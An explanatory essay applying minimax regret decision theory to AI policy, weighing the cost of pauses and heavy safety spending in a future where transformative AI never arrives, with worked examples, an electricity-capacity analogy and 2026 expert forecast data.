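# Futures without transformative AI and the regret cost of heavy safety preparation

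## What does it mean to regret preparing for AI?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing a strategy when nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on what may happen. In each possible future, a strategy's regret is how far it falls short of the strategy that would have worked best. The rule is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. In AI policy, the strategies range from light oversight to a long halt in developing the most capable systems. The futures differ in whether AI ever becomes transformative, meaning it changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it never does, a pause, a large safety budget or a strict licensing regime still means giving something up, although the danger that justified it never existed.

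Writers on AI disagree over how much that cost should count. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, gives it little weight. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he presents the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown to be negotiated by the United States and China. If AI is heading only for a few "gee-whiz" innovations in the 2040s, he writes, then he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it would matter a good deal. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, and that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology".

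Part of this disagreement comes from the two sides picturing different worlds. Alexander pictures one where AI yields some clever gadgets. Narayanan and Kapoor picture AI reorganising workplaces over several decades, as electric motors reorganised factories, and a society that obstructs such a technology loses a lot. Alexander also thinks that obstructing technology is generally harmful. In the same essay he calls preventing technological progress historically one of the worst possible bets, and says that even small doses of it lead to poverty and death. His indifference therefore seems to rest on AI being worth little in the world he pictures. The remaining question is how much would be lost, which decision theory can state precisely.

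### Regret as a number

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the measure in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of a book by Abraham Wald. Wald had studied the maximin rule, which looks only at the worst outcome of each action and takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Savage thought this too pessimistic. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out both rules in a common notation. Let w(c, s) be the welfare that action c yields when the true state of the world is s. Then

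regret(c, s) = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)

where d runs over all the available actions, and minimax regret recommends the action c that solves

min over c of [ max over s of regret(c, s) ].

Maximin instead selects the action c with the highest worst-case w, solving max over c of [ min over s of w(c, s) ]. Maximising expected value also requires a probability for every state. It selects the action with the highest probability-weighted average of w.

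Savage came to avoid the word "regret". In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he calls the quantity "loss" because he thought "regret" was charged with emotion and might suggest that the person eventually finds out what he missed. A society can have a large regret in this technical sense without feeling anything or ever being able to calculate it.

In one of Savage's examples, a man owns a ladder that may be dangerously defective. He can throw it away and buy a new one, which lowers his welfare by 1 unit whether or not the old ladder is sound. Or he can use it, which raises his welfare by 1 if the ladder is sound and lowers it by 10, through injuries, if it is not. The regret for each choice is the difference between the welfare it gives him and the most he could have had with the ladder in that condition.

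| | Ladder defective | Ladder sound | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 (regret 0) | −1 (regret 2) | 2 |
| Use the old one | −10 (regret 9) | +1 (regret 0) | 9 |

Buying the new ladder is the precaution here, and the 2 in its row is the owner's regret if the old ladder had no defect. This is more than the outlay of 1 because regret also counts the benefit he gave up. If he must choose one row outright, the new ladder is the better choice under minimax regret. It is also better under maximin, because its worst outcome is −1 and the old ladder's is −10. Under expected value, the choice depends on the chance p of a defect. Using the old ladder is worth 1 − 11p on average, which is better than −1 whenever p is below 2/11, or about 18 percent.

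Minimax regret and maximin give different recommendations once the owner can test the ladder. Suppose a free test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever the ladder's condition, and he uses the ladder only if it passes. His average regret is then 0.9 if the ladder is defective (a tenth of 9) and 0.2 if it is sound (a tenth of 2). Minimax regret recommends testing, because the larger of these is well below the maximum regret of 2 from throwing the ladder away. Maximin still recommends throwing it away, because if the ladder is defective his average welfare is −1.9 with the test and a certain −1 without it. Any imperfect test fails in the same way. Savage thought maximin's recommendation plainly absurd.

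Maximin is similarly insensitive in the case of AI. If only heavy preparation averts a catastrophe, maximin favours heavy preparation however much it wastes in a world without transformative AI, so long as the waste is not as bad as the catastrophe. Under minimax regret, the waste can affect the choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no meaningful foundation. Forecasters have no reference class of similar past events and no precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Policymakers should instead, they say, look for robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. Minimax regret is one way to define this requirement precisely.

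Savage saw, though, that the rule ignores how plausible each outcome is. He imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Betting and declining each carry a regret of one stake if wrong, so the rule recommends tossing a coin, although almost anyone at the time would have called the bet against obsolescence a sound investment. Savage found the rule acceptable, roughly, when the loss it guarantees is small compared with what the alternatives could lose in states that common sense does not dismiss as nearly incredible.

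Dominitz and Manski point out that the chosen action can vary markedly with which states go into the table, even when the options, the welfare function and the rule stay fixed. In his lecture *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (2026), James Doss-Gollin, an engineer who teaches planning for climate risk, similarly calls the claim that robustness measures avoid probabilities "at best, incomplete", since whoever picks the scenarios has already made assumptions about them.

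### Three futures and three strategies

Futures for AI can be grouped into three scenarios. In the *no-transformative-AI scenario*, transformative AI is not attainable before 2100, whatever policy the world chooses. People still have *ordinary AI*, which is useful and spreads gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In the *dangerous scenario*, transformative AI arrives and causes catastrophe unless the world has prepared. In the *benign scenario*, it arrives and goes well without heavy preparation.

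Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" is a broader category than ordinary AI. They call electricity both transformative and normal, expect AI to have large effects over decades, and decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. Given enough time, a few of the futures they would call normal might pass the Industrial Revolution test, and those belong under one of the other two headings. Their essay is therefore relevant to the no-transformative-AI scenario but doesn't describe it.

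In policy, *light preparation* consists of cheap measures that yield information and competence. Most of these are Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations: research on risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, reporting of adverse events, and protection for whistleblowers. *Moderate preparation* adds defences. Governments set up early-warning systems, pay for protection against AI risks that researchers have identified, help defenders such as software developers adopt AI against cyberattacks, and stay ready to change course.

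Narayanan and Kapoor call measures of this kind "no regret" policies, meaning that they help regardless of the future of AI. The formula's standard is stricter: an action has no regret only if no other action would have done better in any future. Light preparation fails this standard because it has very large regret in a dangerous scenario that calls for more than reporting rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend some measures that they don't label "no regret", such as promoting competition through open model releases. Those would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so their regret arises in the dangerous scenario.

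*Heavy preparation* means one or more of three measures: a long pause on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), safety spending on the order of 1% of economic output, and licensing and access restrictions. The restrictions include licences to build or distribute powerful AI, export controls on hardware and software, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The AI Futures Project's plan is an example because it would cap capabilities and halt progress for about ten years at the level of top human experts.

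The *regret price* is the regret of heavy preparation in the scenario without transformative AI, meaning the gap between what heavy preparation achieves there and what the best strategy for that scenario, presumably light preparation, would have achieved. Once that scenario is included, the largest regret of heavy preparation across all scenarios is at least the regret price, however well a pause works in the dangerous scenario. In an expected-value calculation, lives saved in one future can offset growth lost in another, but under minimax regret they cannot.

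A table in Doss-Gollin's lecture happens to illustrate the effect. A town can build a low, medium or high dike, and the sea may rise a little, moderately or a lot. The first four columns of figures below show his regret values in millions of dollars. The last column leaves out the future in which the sea rises only a little.

| | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise | Largest regret | Largest regret without the low-rise future |
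|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dike | 0 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Medium dike | 6 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| High dike | 11 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 1 |

A planner who considers only medium and high rises should build the high dike, whose largest regret is 1. Adding the low-rise future raises that regret to 11 and shifts the recommendation to the medium dike, even though the high dike protects the town as well as before. An equal-weight average over all three futures still favours the high dike, with a mean net benefit of 3.0 against about 2.7 for the medium one.

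The AI case may differ from the dike case. The regret from preparing heavily for transformative AI that never arrives could be small. Heavy preparation also already carries regret in the benign scenario, where it delays or forfeits the gains from a transformation that would have gone well. If that regret is larger, adding a scenario without transformative AI doesn't change heavy preparation's maximum regret, and the ranking stays the same.

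### Why the policy must not produce the future

The argument fails without the words "whatever policy the world chooses" in the definition of the no-transformative-AI scenario. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that in the theory Savage later built, a state is a feature of the world that the agent cannot control. Rain is a state for somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

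A decision table can mislead when the choice affects which state occurs. Teachers of decision theory often illustrate this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she draws up a table with two states, "will pass" and "won't pass". If she will pass, studying only means less fun. If she won't, studying means less fun and she fails anyway. Not studying therefore looks better in both states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with much the same reasoning. The student's mistake is to ignore that studying affects whether she passes.

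The same table can be drawn for AI, using what has actually happened by 2100 as the states. If transformative AI has not arrived, a world that paused has missed some of the benefits of ordinary AI that a world that did not pause has enjoyed. If there has been a catastrophe, the world that paused has suffered it too, on top of the losses from the pause. If transformative AI has gone well, the pause has again brought only losses. Pausing is worse in every column, and the argument uses no facts about AI. The same reasoning would rule out any precaution that requires a sacrifice, including new ladders.

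The student can repair her table by defining each state by how her result depends on studying: she passes whether or not she studies, she fails whether or not she studies, or she passes only if she studies. The three futures for AI are defined in the same way. In the dangerous scenario, the outcome depends on preparation. In the benign scenario, things go well without heavy preparation. In the no-transformative-AI scenario, there is nothing to prepare for, and no policy could have changed that. The choice of policy affects what happens within a future, but not which future occurs.

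If a treaty halted frontier development in 2030 and held, so that 2100 came without transformative AI, all three futures would be compatible with that history. The treaty may have achieved nothing, prevented a catastrophe, or deprived humanity of a second industrial revolution. An economist of 2100 who added up the lost growth and called the total the regret price would be assuming that the treaty achieved nothing. Savage's worry about the word applies here because the pause could keep the people who gave up that growth from learning whether they had needed to.

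Dates can mislead in the same way. Suppose that transformative AI would arrive in 2090 under light preparation, and that a twenty-year pause delays it until 2110. A world that pauses reaches 2100 without transformative AI, but it doesn't count as the no-transformative-AI scenario, because a different policy would have produced the technology in time. A future also doesn't qualify if a crash programme of public investment could have produced transformative AI by 2095. The scenario needs an obstacle that neither money nor haste would remove within the century. One candidate is the slow pace at which firms and institutions absorb new technology, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would remain a limit even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They acknowledge that policy can ease or worsen this limit, so to qualify it would have to hold even under the most helpful policy available.

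The requirement constrains both sides of the dispute, because the regret cost includes only the effects of heavy preparation on a world with ordinary AI. A critic of pauses cannot add the lost cures and wealth that transformative AI would have brought, since those belong to the benign scenario and were never available in this one. If a century passes safely under a pause, a defender cannot subtract an avoided catastrophe from the regret cost, because in this scenario there was none to avoid.

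## When does a future without transformative AI change the recommended strategy?

Whether the regret from heavy preparation in a future without transformative AI changes the choice of strategy depends on how much a lighter strategy could lose if the danger is real, and how much heavy preparation already loses in the other futures on the list. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a similar comparison that doctors face when choosing whether to watch a patient at risk of an illness or treat aggressively. He argues that recognising both illness and side effects as harmful does not settle the choice, because the answer depends on how large each harm is.

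### The condition with two strategies

Suppose that light and heavy preparation are the only strategies, and that light preparation is the best available in the no-transformative-AI scenario, so its regret there is zero. Let

- c be the regret price,
- r be the largest regret of heavy preparation in any other scenario, and
- b be the largest regret of light preparation.

Before the no-transformative-AI scenario joins the list, minimax regret recommends heavy preparation if r is smaller than b. Once it joins, heavy preparation's largest regret becomes either r or c, whichever is greater. Light preparation's largest regret is still b. The recommendation therefore moves from heavy to light only if

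r < b < c.

Suppose b is 500. If r is 600, light preparation is recommended with or without the new scenario. If r is 100 and c is 200, heavy preparation is recommended either way. If r is 100 and c is 700, the new scenario changes the recommendation from heavy to light. With r at 100, the new scenario has no effect on the recommendation if c is 499 but reverses it if c is 501. The new scenario can never change the recommendation from light to heavy, because it adds regret only to heavy preparation.

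This condition is hard to meet. Light preparation does worst in the dangerous scenario, so b is roughly the harm that heavy preparation would have prevented there. To win the argument with the no-transformative-AI scenario, a critic of pauses who accepts that these are the only two options has to claim that an unnecessary pause would do more harm than the catastrophe a necessary one would avert. Most critics would rather argue that there are other options, and judging by the numbers below, they seem right to concentrate on that.

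With two strategies and two futures, a planner who refuses to assign probabilities and follows minimax regret makes the same choice as one who maximises expected value and thinks the two futures equally likely. Let p be the probability of the dangerous scenario and 1 − p that of the scenario without transformative AI, and suppose that heavy preparation is best if the danger is real. The expected regret of light preparation is then pb, and that of heavy preparation is (1 − p)c. If p is one half, heavy preparation has the lower expected regret exactly when c is less than b, which is also the condition for minimax regret to recommend it.

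Minimax regret chooses as if danger and no danger were equally likely, an assumption many people would reject if it were stated openly. Suppose that light preparation has a regret of b = 1,000 if the danger is real, heavy preparation has a regret of c = 200 if it isn't, and a planner thinks the chance of danger is 10%. Light preparation has an expected regret of 100 and heavy preparation 180, so expected value favours light preparation, but minimax regret favours heavy. The two rules can also disagree in the opposite direction. If b is 200, c is 300 and the chance of danger is 90%, expected value favours heavy preparation and minimax regret favours light.

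### An illustrative matrix

A third option changes the comparison a good deal. The table below gives losses as a percentage of one year's world output, so a loss of 1,000 is ten years of output. The numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 0 (regret 0) | 2 (regret 2) | 15 (regret 15) |
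| Dangerous | 1,000 (regret 885) | 400 (regret 285) | 115 (regret 0) |
| Largest regret | 885 | 285 | 15 |

Heavy preparation costs 15 if transformative AI never comes. In the dangerous scenario it also costs 15, and 100 of harm still occurs. Its largest regret is 15, far below that of the other strategies, so it is the minimax regret choice.

The *switching value* is the regret price at which the recommendation changes. Here it is 285, the largest regret of moderate preparation. The regret price would have to rise nineteenfold, to almost three years of world output, before moderate preparation became the better choice. If moderate preparation were not available, the switching value would be 885. Having a middle option therefore lowers the switching value by about two-thirds, and one that gave more protection would lower it further. For example, if moderate preparation could hold the loss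 in the dangerous scenario to 150 instead of 400, its regret there would be 35, and any regret price above 35 would rule out heavy preparation.

The figure of 285 assumes that only heavy preparation's loss in the no-transformative-AI scenario changes. That assumption fits a disagreement about how much ordinary AI is worth over a century without anything more powerful. If heavy preparation's loss were higher in both futures, the threshold would be lower. Its loss in the dangerous scenario would be 100 + c, and moderate preparation's regret there would be 400 − (100 + c), or 300 − c. The two strategies' regrets would then be equal at c = 150. The threshold falls because the added loss raises heavy preparation's regret where the danger is absent and reduces its advantage over moderate preparation where the danger is real.

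Regret analysis can still take probabilities into account. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study of climate policy in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. They measured each policy by its regret, then mapped which policy was preferable at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from classical assumptions. The same approach works for the matrix. Light preparation has the lowest expected loss if the chance of the dangerous scenario is below about 0.3%, moderate preparation if it is between about 0.3% and 4.4%, and heavy preparation if it is higher.

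Minimax regret recommends heavy preparation at every regret cost from 15 to 285, but heavy preparation has the lowest expected loss only if danger is likely enough. The chance of danger must exceed 4.4% at a regret cost of 15, about 26% at 100, and about 50% at 285. A reader who thinks the chance is a few percent therefore has reason to be uneasy about heavy preparation long before the regret cost reaches the switching value.

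### When delay is the larger cost

The matrix so far leaves out the benign scenario. Suppose the losses there are 0 for light preparation, 20 for moderate and 300 for heavy, because a long pause delays a very large improvement in living standards. Light preparation is best in this scenario, so the regrets are also 0, 20 and 300. The largest regrets across all three futures are now 885, 285 and 300, so moderate preparation is the minimax regret choice.

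The regret price no longer affects the result because heavy preparation's *binding scenario*, the future in which its regret is largest, is the benign one. Cutting the regret price from 15 to zero would leave heavy preparation's largest regret at 300, and raising the price to 1,000 would only worsen a strategy that already loses. But the margin is narrow, and if the delay cost were 280 instead of 300, heavy preparation would win again. A regret price above 285 would then again overturn that result.

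If a pause always loses more in a benign future than in one with only ordinary AI, c is smaller than r and the general condition can't hold. There is a fair argument that it does always lose more, because a pause in a benign future delays the gains from the transformation as well as those from ordinary AI.

Restrictions may last longer in a world without transformative AI. In a benign future, developers may eventually be able to show that the powerful systems are safe, and governments can then lift the pause. If the powerful systems never arrive, there may be nothing to test, and officials could go on expecting them for decades while renewing restrictions that also hold back ordinary uses. A century of modest losses could then exceed the loss from a shorter delay to a larger gain. The no-transformative-AI scenario therefore matters most for a policy with no clear condition for ending it,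 and for an analyst who excludes the benign scenario because they believe transformative AI would nearly always be catastrophic without heavy preparation.

### Strategies that nobody chooses

Regret measures how far each strategy falls short of the best one available, so adding a strategy can change the ranking of the others even if nobody would adopt the new one. Decision theorists call this a failure of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose somebody proposes an indefinite pause, which loses 30 in the no-transformative-AI scenario, 85 in the dangerous scenario and 500 in the benign one. The table shows the regrets that change, before and after the proposal.

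| | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Indefinite pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 0 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Dangerous | 885, then 915 | 285, then 315 | 0, then 30 | 0 |
| Benign | 0 | 20 | 300 | 500 |
| Largest regret | 885, then 915 | 285, then 315 | 300 | 500 |

Minimax regret rules out the indefinite pause, whose largest regret is 500. But the pause does slightly better than heavy preparation in the dangerous scenario, so including it as an option adds 30 to every other strategy's regret there. This raises moderate preparation's largest regret to 315, and heavy preparation becomes the recommended strategy because its largest regret is only 300.

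Enthusiasts for AI can do the same in the other direction. To the first matrix, which has only the no-transformative-AI and dangerous scenarios, they could add a massive programme to spread ordinary AI. Suppose it brings a gain of 290 if transformative AI never comes and a loss of 1,100 if the danger is real. Minimax regret rejects this programme too, since its regret in the dangerous scenario is 985. But the programme raises the best payoff in the no-transformative-AI scenario by 290, which brings heavy preparation's regret there to 305 and moderate preparation's to 292, so the recommendation moves from heavy to moderate preparation. The regret from a pause therefore depends partly on how good a use of ordinary AI the analyst is willing to imagine.

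Anderson and Zachary (2022) show in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that if a strategy is strictly the cheapest in even one scenario, someone can always add an option that makes minimax regret select that strategy. They worry that firms could use this to game a planner's choice between competing projects. The same concern applies to any AI policy analysis that takes its options from the public debate, because advocates write most of the proposals.

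They also construct a case in which minimax regret selects a compromise that no set of probabilities could justify. The compromise loses 4, 3 and 3 in three scenarios. A second option loses 0, 5 and 2, and a third loses 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret selects the compromise because its largest regret is 4, against 5 for each of the others. But the losses of the other two options average 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which is less than the compromise loses in every scenario, so at least one of them has a lower expected loss whatever the probabilities. An advocate of a middle course on AI should check that it isn't a compromise of this kind. Moderate preparation in the illustrative matrix isn't, because if only the dangerous and benign scenarios are possible, it has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of danger is between about 3% and 50%.

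### Why budgets shrink and pauses flip

The sudden reversal at the switching value occurs because the planner must take one strategy whole. *Econometrics For Decision Making*, published in 2019, sets out a result by Manski for a planner who can give one treatment to a fraction of a population and another treatment to the rest. Applied to light and heavy preparation in the two-future case, a fraction z under heavy preparation has a regret of zc if transformative AI never comes and (1 − z)b if the danger is real. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which gives

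z = b / (b + c).

If the regret price is tiny, heavy preparation covers nearly everyone. This fraction falls smoothly as the price rises, reaching one half when c equals b. A planner who has to pick a single treatment should pick heavy preparation when the fraction is above one half and light preparation when it is below, so the planner's choice switches abruptly at c = b even though the fraction changes gradually.

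*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains that splitting also lowers the largest regret, to bc/(b + c). If b and c are both 500, either strategy alone risks a regret of 500, while an even split risks 250. The paper treats the fraction as the probability of choosing each action at random, so the regret is an average over the possible draws. A government could in theory draw lots to decide whether to pause AI, but it is hard to imagine one doing so. Halting half the developers instead wouldn't halve the danger if any one of them could cause the catastrophe.

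Spending is much easier to divide, because a safety budget can take any size. Let x be the amount spent, again as a percentage of one year's world output. If transformative AI never comes, the loss is simply x. If the danger is real, suppose that the loss is

L·exp(−kx) + x

where L is the harm with no spending and k measures how effective the spending is. The exponential term means that each further unit of spending removes the same proportion of the harm that remains, so that the first units prevent the most. The best budget can then be found in three steps.

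1. A planner certain of danger would spend until the last unit prevented just one unit of harm, which happens at x = ln(kL)/k. The loss at that point is (1 + ln(kL))/k. This assumes that kL is greater than 1, since otherwise no spending is worthwhile.

2. The regret of spending x in the dangerous scenario is therefore L·exp(−kx) + x − (1 + ln(kL))/k. In the no-transformative-AI scenario the best budget is zero, so the regret is x.

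3. Regret from overspending rises with x, and regret from underspending falls until x reaches the level that is best under danger. The largest regret is smallest where the two are equal. The x on each side cancels, leaving L·exp(−kx) = (1 + ln(kL))/k, and so

x* = (1/k)[ln(kL) − ln(1 + ln(kL))].

For example, if L = 1,000 and k = 1, a planner who considers only the dangerous scenario spends 6.9% of a year's output. Also considering the future without transformative AI reduces this to 4.8%, a cut of about 30%. In the dangerous scenario, that cut increases the harm that gets through almost eightfold, from 1 to 7.9.

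An expected-value planner who puts the chance of danger at p spends ln(pkL)/k. This equals the minimax-regret budget x* when p is 1/(1 + ln(kL)), or about 13% in this example. That probability is well below the one half in the two-strategy case because early spending prevents so much harm that even a modest chance of danger justifies it.

The table varies the size of the danger and keeps k at 1. These numbers too are illustrations.

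| Harm without spending (L) | Budget if danger is certain | Minimax-regret budget | Implied chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 11.1 | 7% |

A catastrophe ten thousand times worse raises the minimax-regret budget less than fourfold, because spending at this effectiveness soon removes most of the harm. The budget depends more on the effectiveness, k. Setting k = 1 is very optimistic, since it means that spending 1% of a year's output removes 63% of the danger. If k is 0.01 and L is still 1,000, the budget under certain danger is 230, or more than two years of output, and the no-transformative-AI scenario cuts it by more than half, to 111. But the budget x* stays positive as long as kL is greater than 1, which means that some spending would be worthwhile if the danger were real.

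Now suppose the government faces the same losses, with L at 1,000 and k at 1, but can only spend 6.9 or nothing. Spending 6.9 has a regret of 6.9 if transformative AI never comes, while spending nothing has a regret of about 992 if the danger is real. The government should therefore spend the full amount, and adding the no-transformative-AI scenario doesn't change that. The same scenario cuts an adjustable budget by 30%. It has no effect on the all-or-nothing choice until the regret price passes the switching value, after which the government should spend nothing.

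Negotiators can vary the length of a pause. If each extra month added some protection, a future without transformative AI would call for a shorter pause rather than none. But the choice is closer to all or nothing if a pause protects only when it lasts long enough for some safety problem to be solved, or only when every major developer takes part. In that case, a partial pause may have much of the downside of a full one and almost none of the benefit.

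The benign scenario may also account for some of the cut in spending. If safety spending is wasted there, its regret is x, just as in a world without transformative AI. A planner who had already included the benign scenario would have chosen 4.8, and adding another future in which the money is wasted would not change that choice.

### The two futures that decide

Anderson and Zachary prove that, for adjustable choices, considering more futures usually doesn't make the analysis less dependent on any one of them. Suppose a planner sets n quantities, each of which can vary continuously, and regret in every scenario rises as the planner moves away from what would be best there. Under some further technical conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax-regret choice, and the planner could delete all the others without changing it.

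For a single budget, n is 1, so at most two scenarios matter. Spending more must increase regret in one of them, and spending less must increase it in one, or the planner would change the budget. In the spending example, these are the no-transformative-AI and dangerous scenarios. Adding a milder dangerous scenario, with L at 100, leaves the budget at 4.8, while adding a worse one, with L at 10,000, raises it to 6.9. A planner who chose both a safety budget and the length of a pause would need at most three scenarios.

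The limit does not apply to a choice among separate options. Anderson and Zachary give an example with five scenarios in which a planner can accept or reject each of three projects. Under minimax regret, the planner should reject all three. Removing any one of the scenarios changes the answer, and each removal leads to a different set of projects. The recommendation on whether to have a licensing regime, an export ban or a pause could likewise depend on every future on the list.

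Anderson and Zachary's main practical case is electricity in Great Britain, where the authorities must secure generating capacity years before they know how much people will need. Too little capacity risks blackouts, and too much wastes money. Zachary had already studied this case in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016), and noted that the risk of a shortfall falls roughly exponentially as capacity increases, while the cost of capacity rises linearly. The safety-spending formula has the same form.

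The system operator, National Grid, considered 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20, five of them major and 14 minor. It valued electricity that customers needed but didn't get at £17,000 per megawatt-hour, and put the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt per year. Minimax regret gave a target of 47.8 gigawatts. Two of the minor scenarios, one with low demand and the other with a cold winter, determined this figure, and the five major scenarios had no effect on it. National Grid recommended 47.9 gigawatts instead, because its procedure allowed only capacities that matched one of its scenarios.

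The dependence on two scenarios did little harm here. Zachary found that an expected-cost calculation would give the same 47.8 gigawatts if the low-demand scenario had a probability of 0.68 and the cold-winter scenario 0.32. Weighting all 19 scenarios equally gave 48.0 gigawatts, and weighting just the five major ones equally gave 47.7. The results were close because the scenarios were spread fairly evenly between the extremes and differed mainly in how much capacity they called for.

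Planners for AI safety have to worry more than electricity planners about the probabilities that minimax regret implies, because reasonable alternatives to the rule lead to nearly the same plan for electricity but not for AI safety. In the spending example, the expected-value budget is 6.2 if the probability of danger is one half, 2.3 if it is 1%, and zero if it is 0.1%, while minimax regret gives 4.8 in every case.

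The electricity planners have had to adjust the results. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) describes how the operator, now called NESO, has moved more of the uncertainty into statistical simulations and left fewer scenarios in the regret calculation. To keep its target as cautious as in earlier years, NESO added a premium of 0.4 gigawatts to the regret result for 2027–28 and recommended 5.0 gigawatts for the auction held a year ahead. The panel supported the premium but called it ad hoc, and asked for a more formal treatment of risk. NESO could make this correction because it had a record of earlier targets that ministers had accepted, but nobody has a comparable record for transformative AI.

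Dominitz and Manski warn that a planner can list too few futures or too many. Leaving out a realistic future amounts to claiming knowledge that nobody has, and including every conceivable one ignores credible information. In a minimax-regret analysis, listing too many can let a barely credible extreme determine the whole policy.

Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise between refusing to assign any probabilities and specifying all of them. The planner states only which scenarios are less likely than others, then minimises the worst expected regret consistent with those statements. In the two-future matrix, suppose the planner says only that a future without transformative AI is no more likely than the dangerous one. Its probability is then at most one half, so if heavy preparation's regret in that future is c, its worst expected regret is c/2. Moderate preparation's is still 285, because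 danger could be certain, so the switching value doubles to 570. If the planner instead says that danger is no more likely than a future without transformative AI, heavy preparation's worst expected regret is c and moderate preparation's falls to half of 285 plus half of 2, so the switching value drops to 143.5. Reversing the judgement about which future is more likely therefore changes the switching value by a factor of about four.

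## Is a century without transformative AI still plausible?

By late 2026, most forecasters expected AI to match skilled professionals at intellectual work this century, and some expected it to begin rapidly improving itself as early as 2027. A century without transformative AI is still plausible, but it has become harder to defend by arguing that the technology will soon stop improving. A better argument is that very capable AI might change the economy less than its developers expect.

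### Three versions of the scenario

In one version, AI stalls near its present level, which is already high. METR, a nonprofit, rates AI models by how long a human programmer would need for the programming tasks they can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's figures as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours), but even 5 hours is about 75 times GPT-4's result.

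A stall would have to end this improvement soon and then last until 2100. That is slightly longer than the 70 years since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, whose organisers hoped to make significant progress towards machine intelligence in two months. Research can stay in a dead end for a long time. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers sidelined neural networks, on which today's systems rely, for many decades. But they accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely.

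In another version, capabilities keep rising but the economy absorbs them slowly, though slow adoption alone wouldn't rule out transformative AI this century. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the historian Paul David's finding that electricity took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics. If AI took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the gains would appear in the early 2060s, with almost four decades of the century left.

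Absorption would therefore have to be much slower than it was for electricity, or the total effect would have to stay smaller than that of the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the effect could stay limited because, when machines take over a task, its cost and value fall and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. AI could then keep passing new tests for decades while human labour remained the main constraint on output.

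In the remaining version, AI stays ordinary while growth stagnates for other reasons, such as an ageing population or a shortage of energy. The stagnation would have to deprive AI developers of money, chips and electricity for decades. It would also need a cause that no policy could remove, since otherwise a better policy would have made transformative AI attainable. This stagnation had not begun by May 2026, when *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) described economic growth as average and unemployment as still under 5%.

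### What forecasters expect by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

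The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by the standards of 2025. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

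The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this agreement comes at all, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

These dates leave out the chance that the panel never agrees. The experts gave an 80% chance of agreement this century and, if the panel does agree, an even chance that it does so by 2050. Together, these imply a probability of about 40% by 2050. By the same rough calculation, the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

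The question was about agreement among panellists, so the other 20% isn't the chance of a century without transformative AI. A system might meet the definition while half the panel denied it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) identified a related problem in an earlier LEAP round. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would eventually describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as probabilities. A forecaster who was sure that 30% of the panel would call progress rapid would have answered 30%, even if she saw no chance of a majority doing so. The institute revised its report. The 2026 question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability of a majority verdict.

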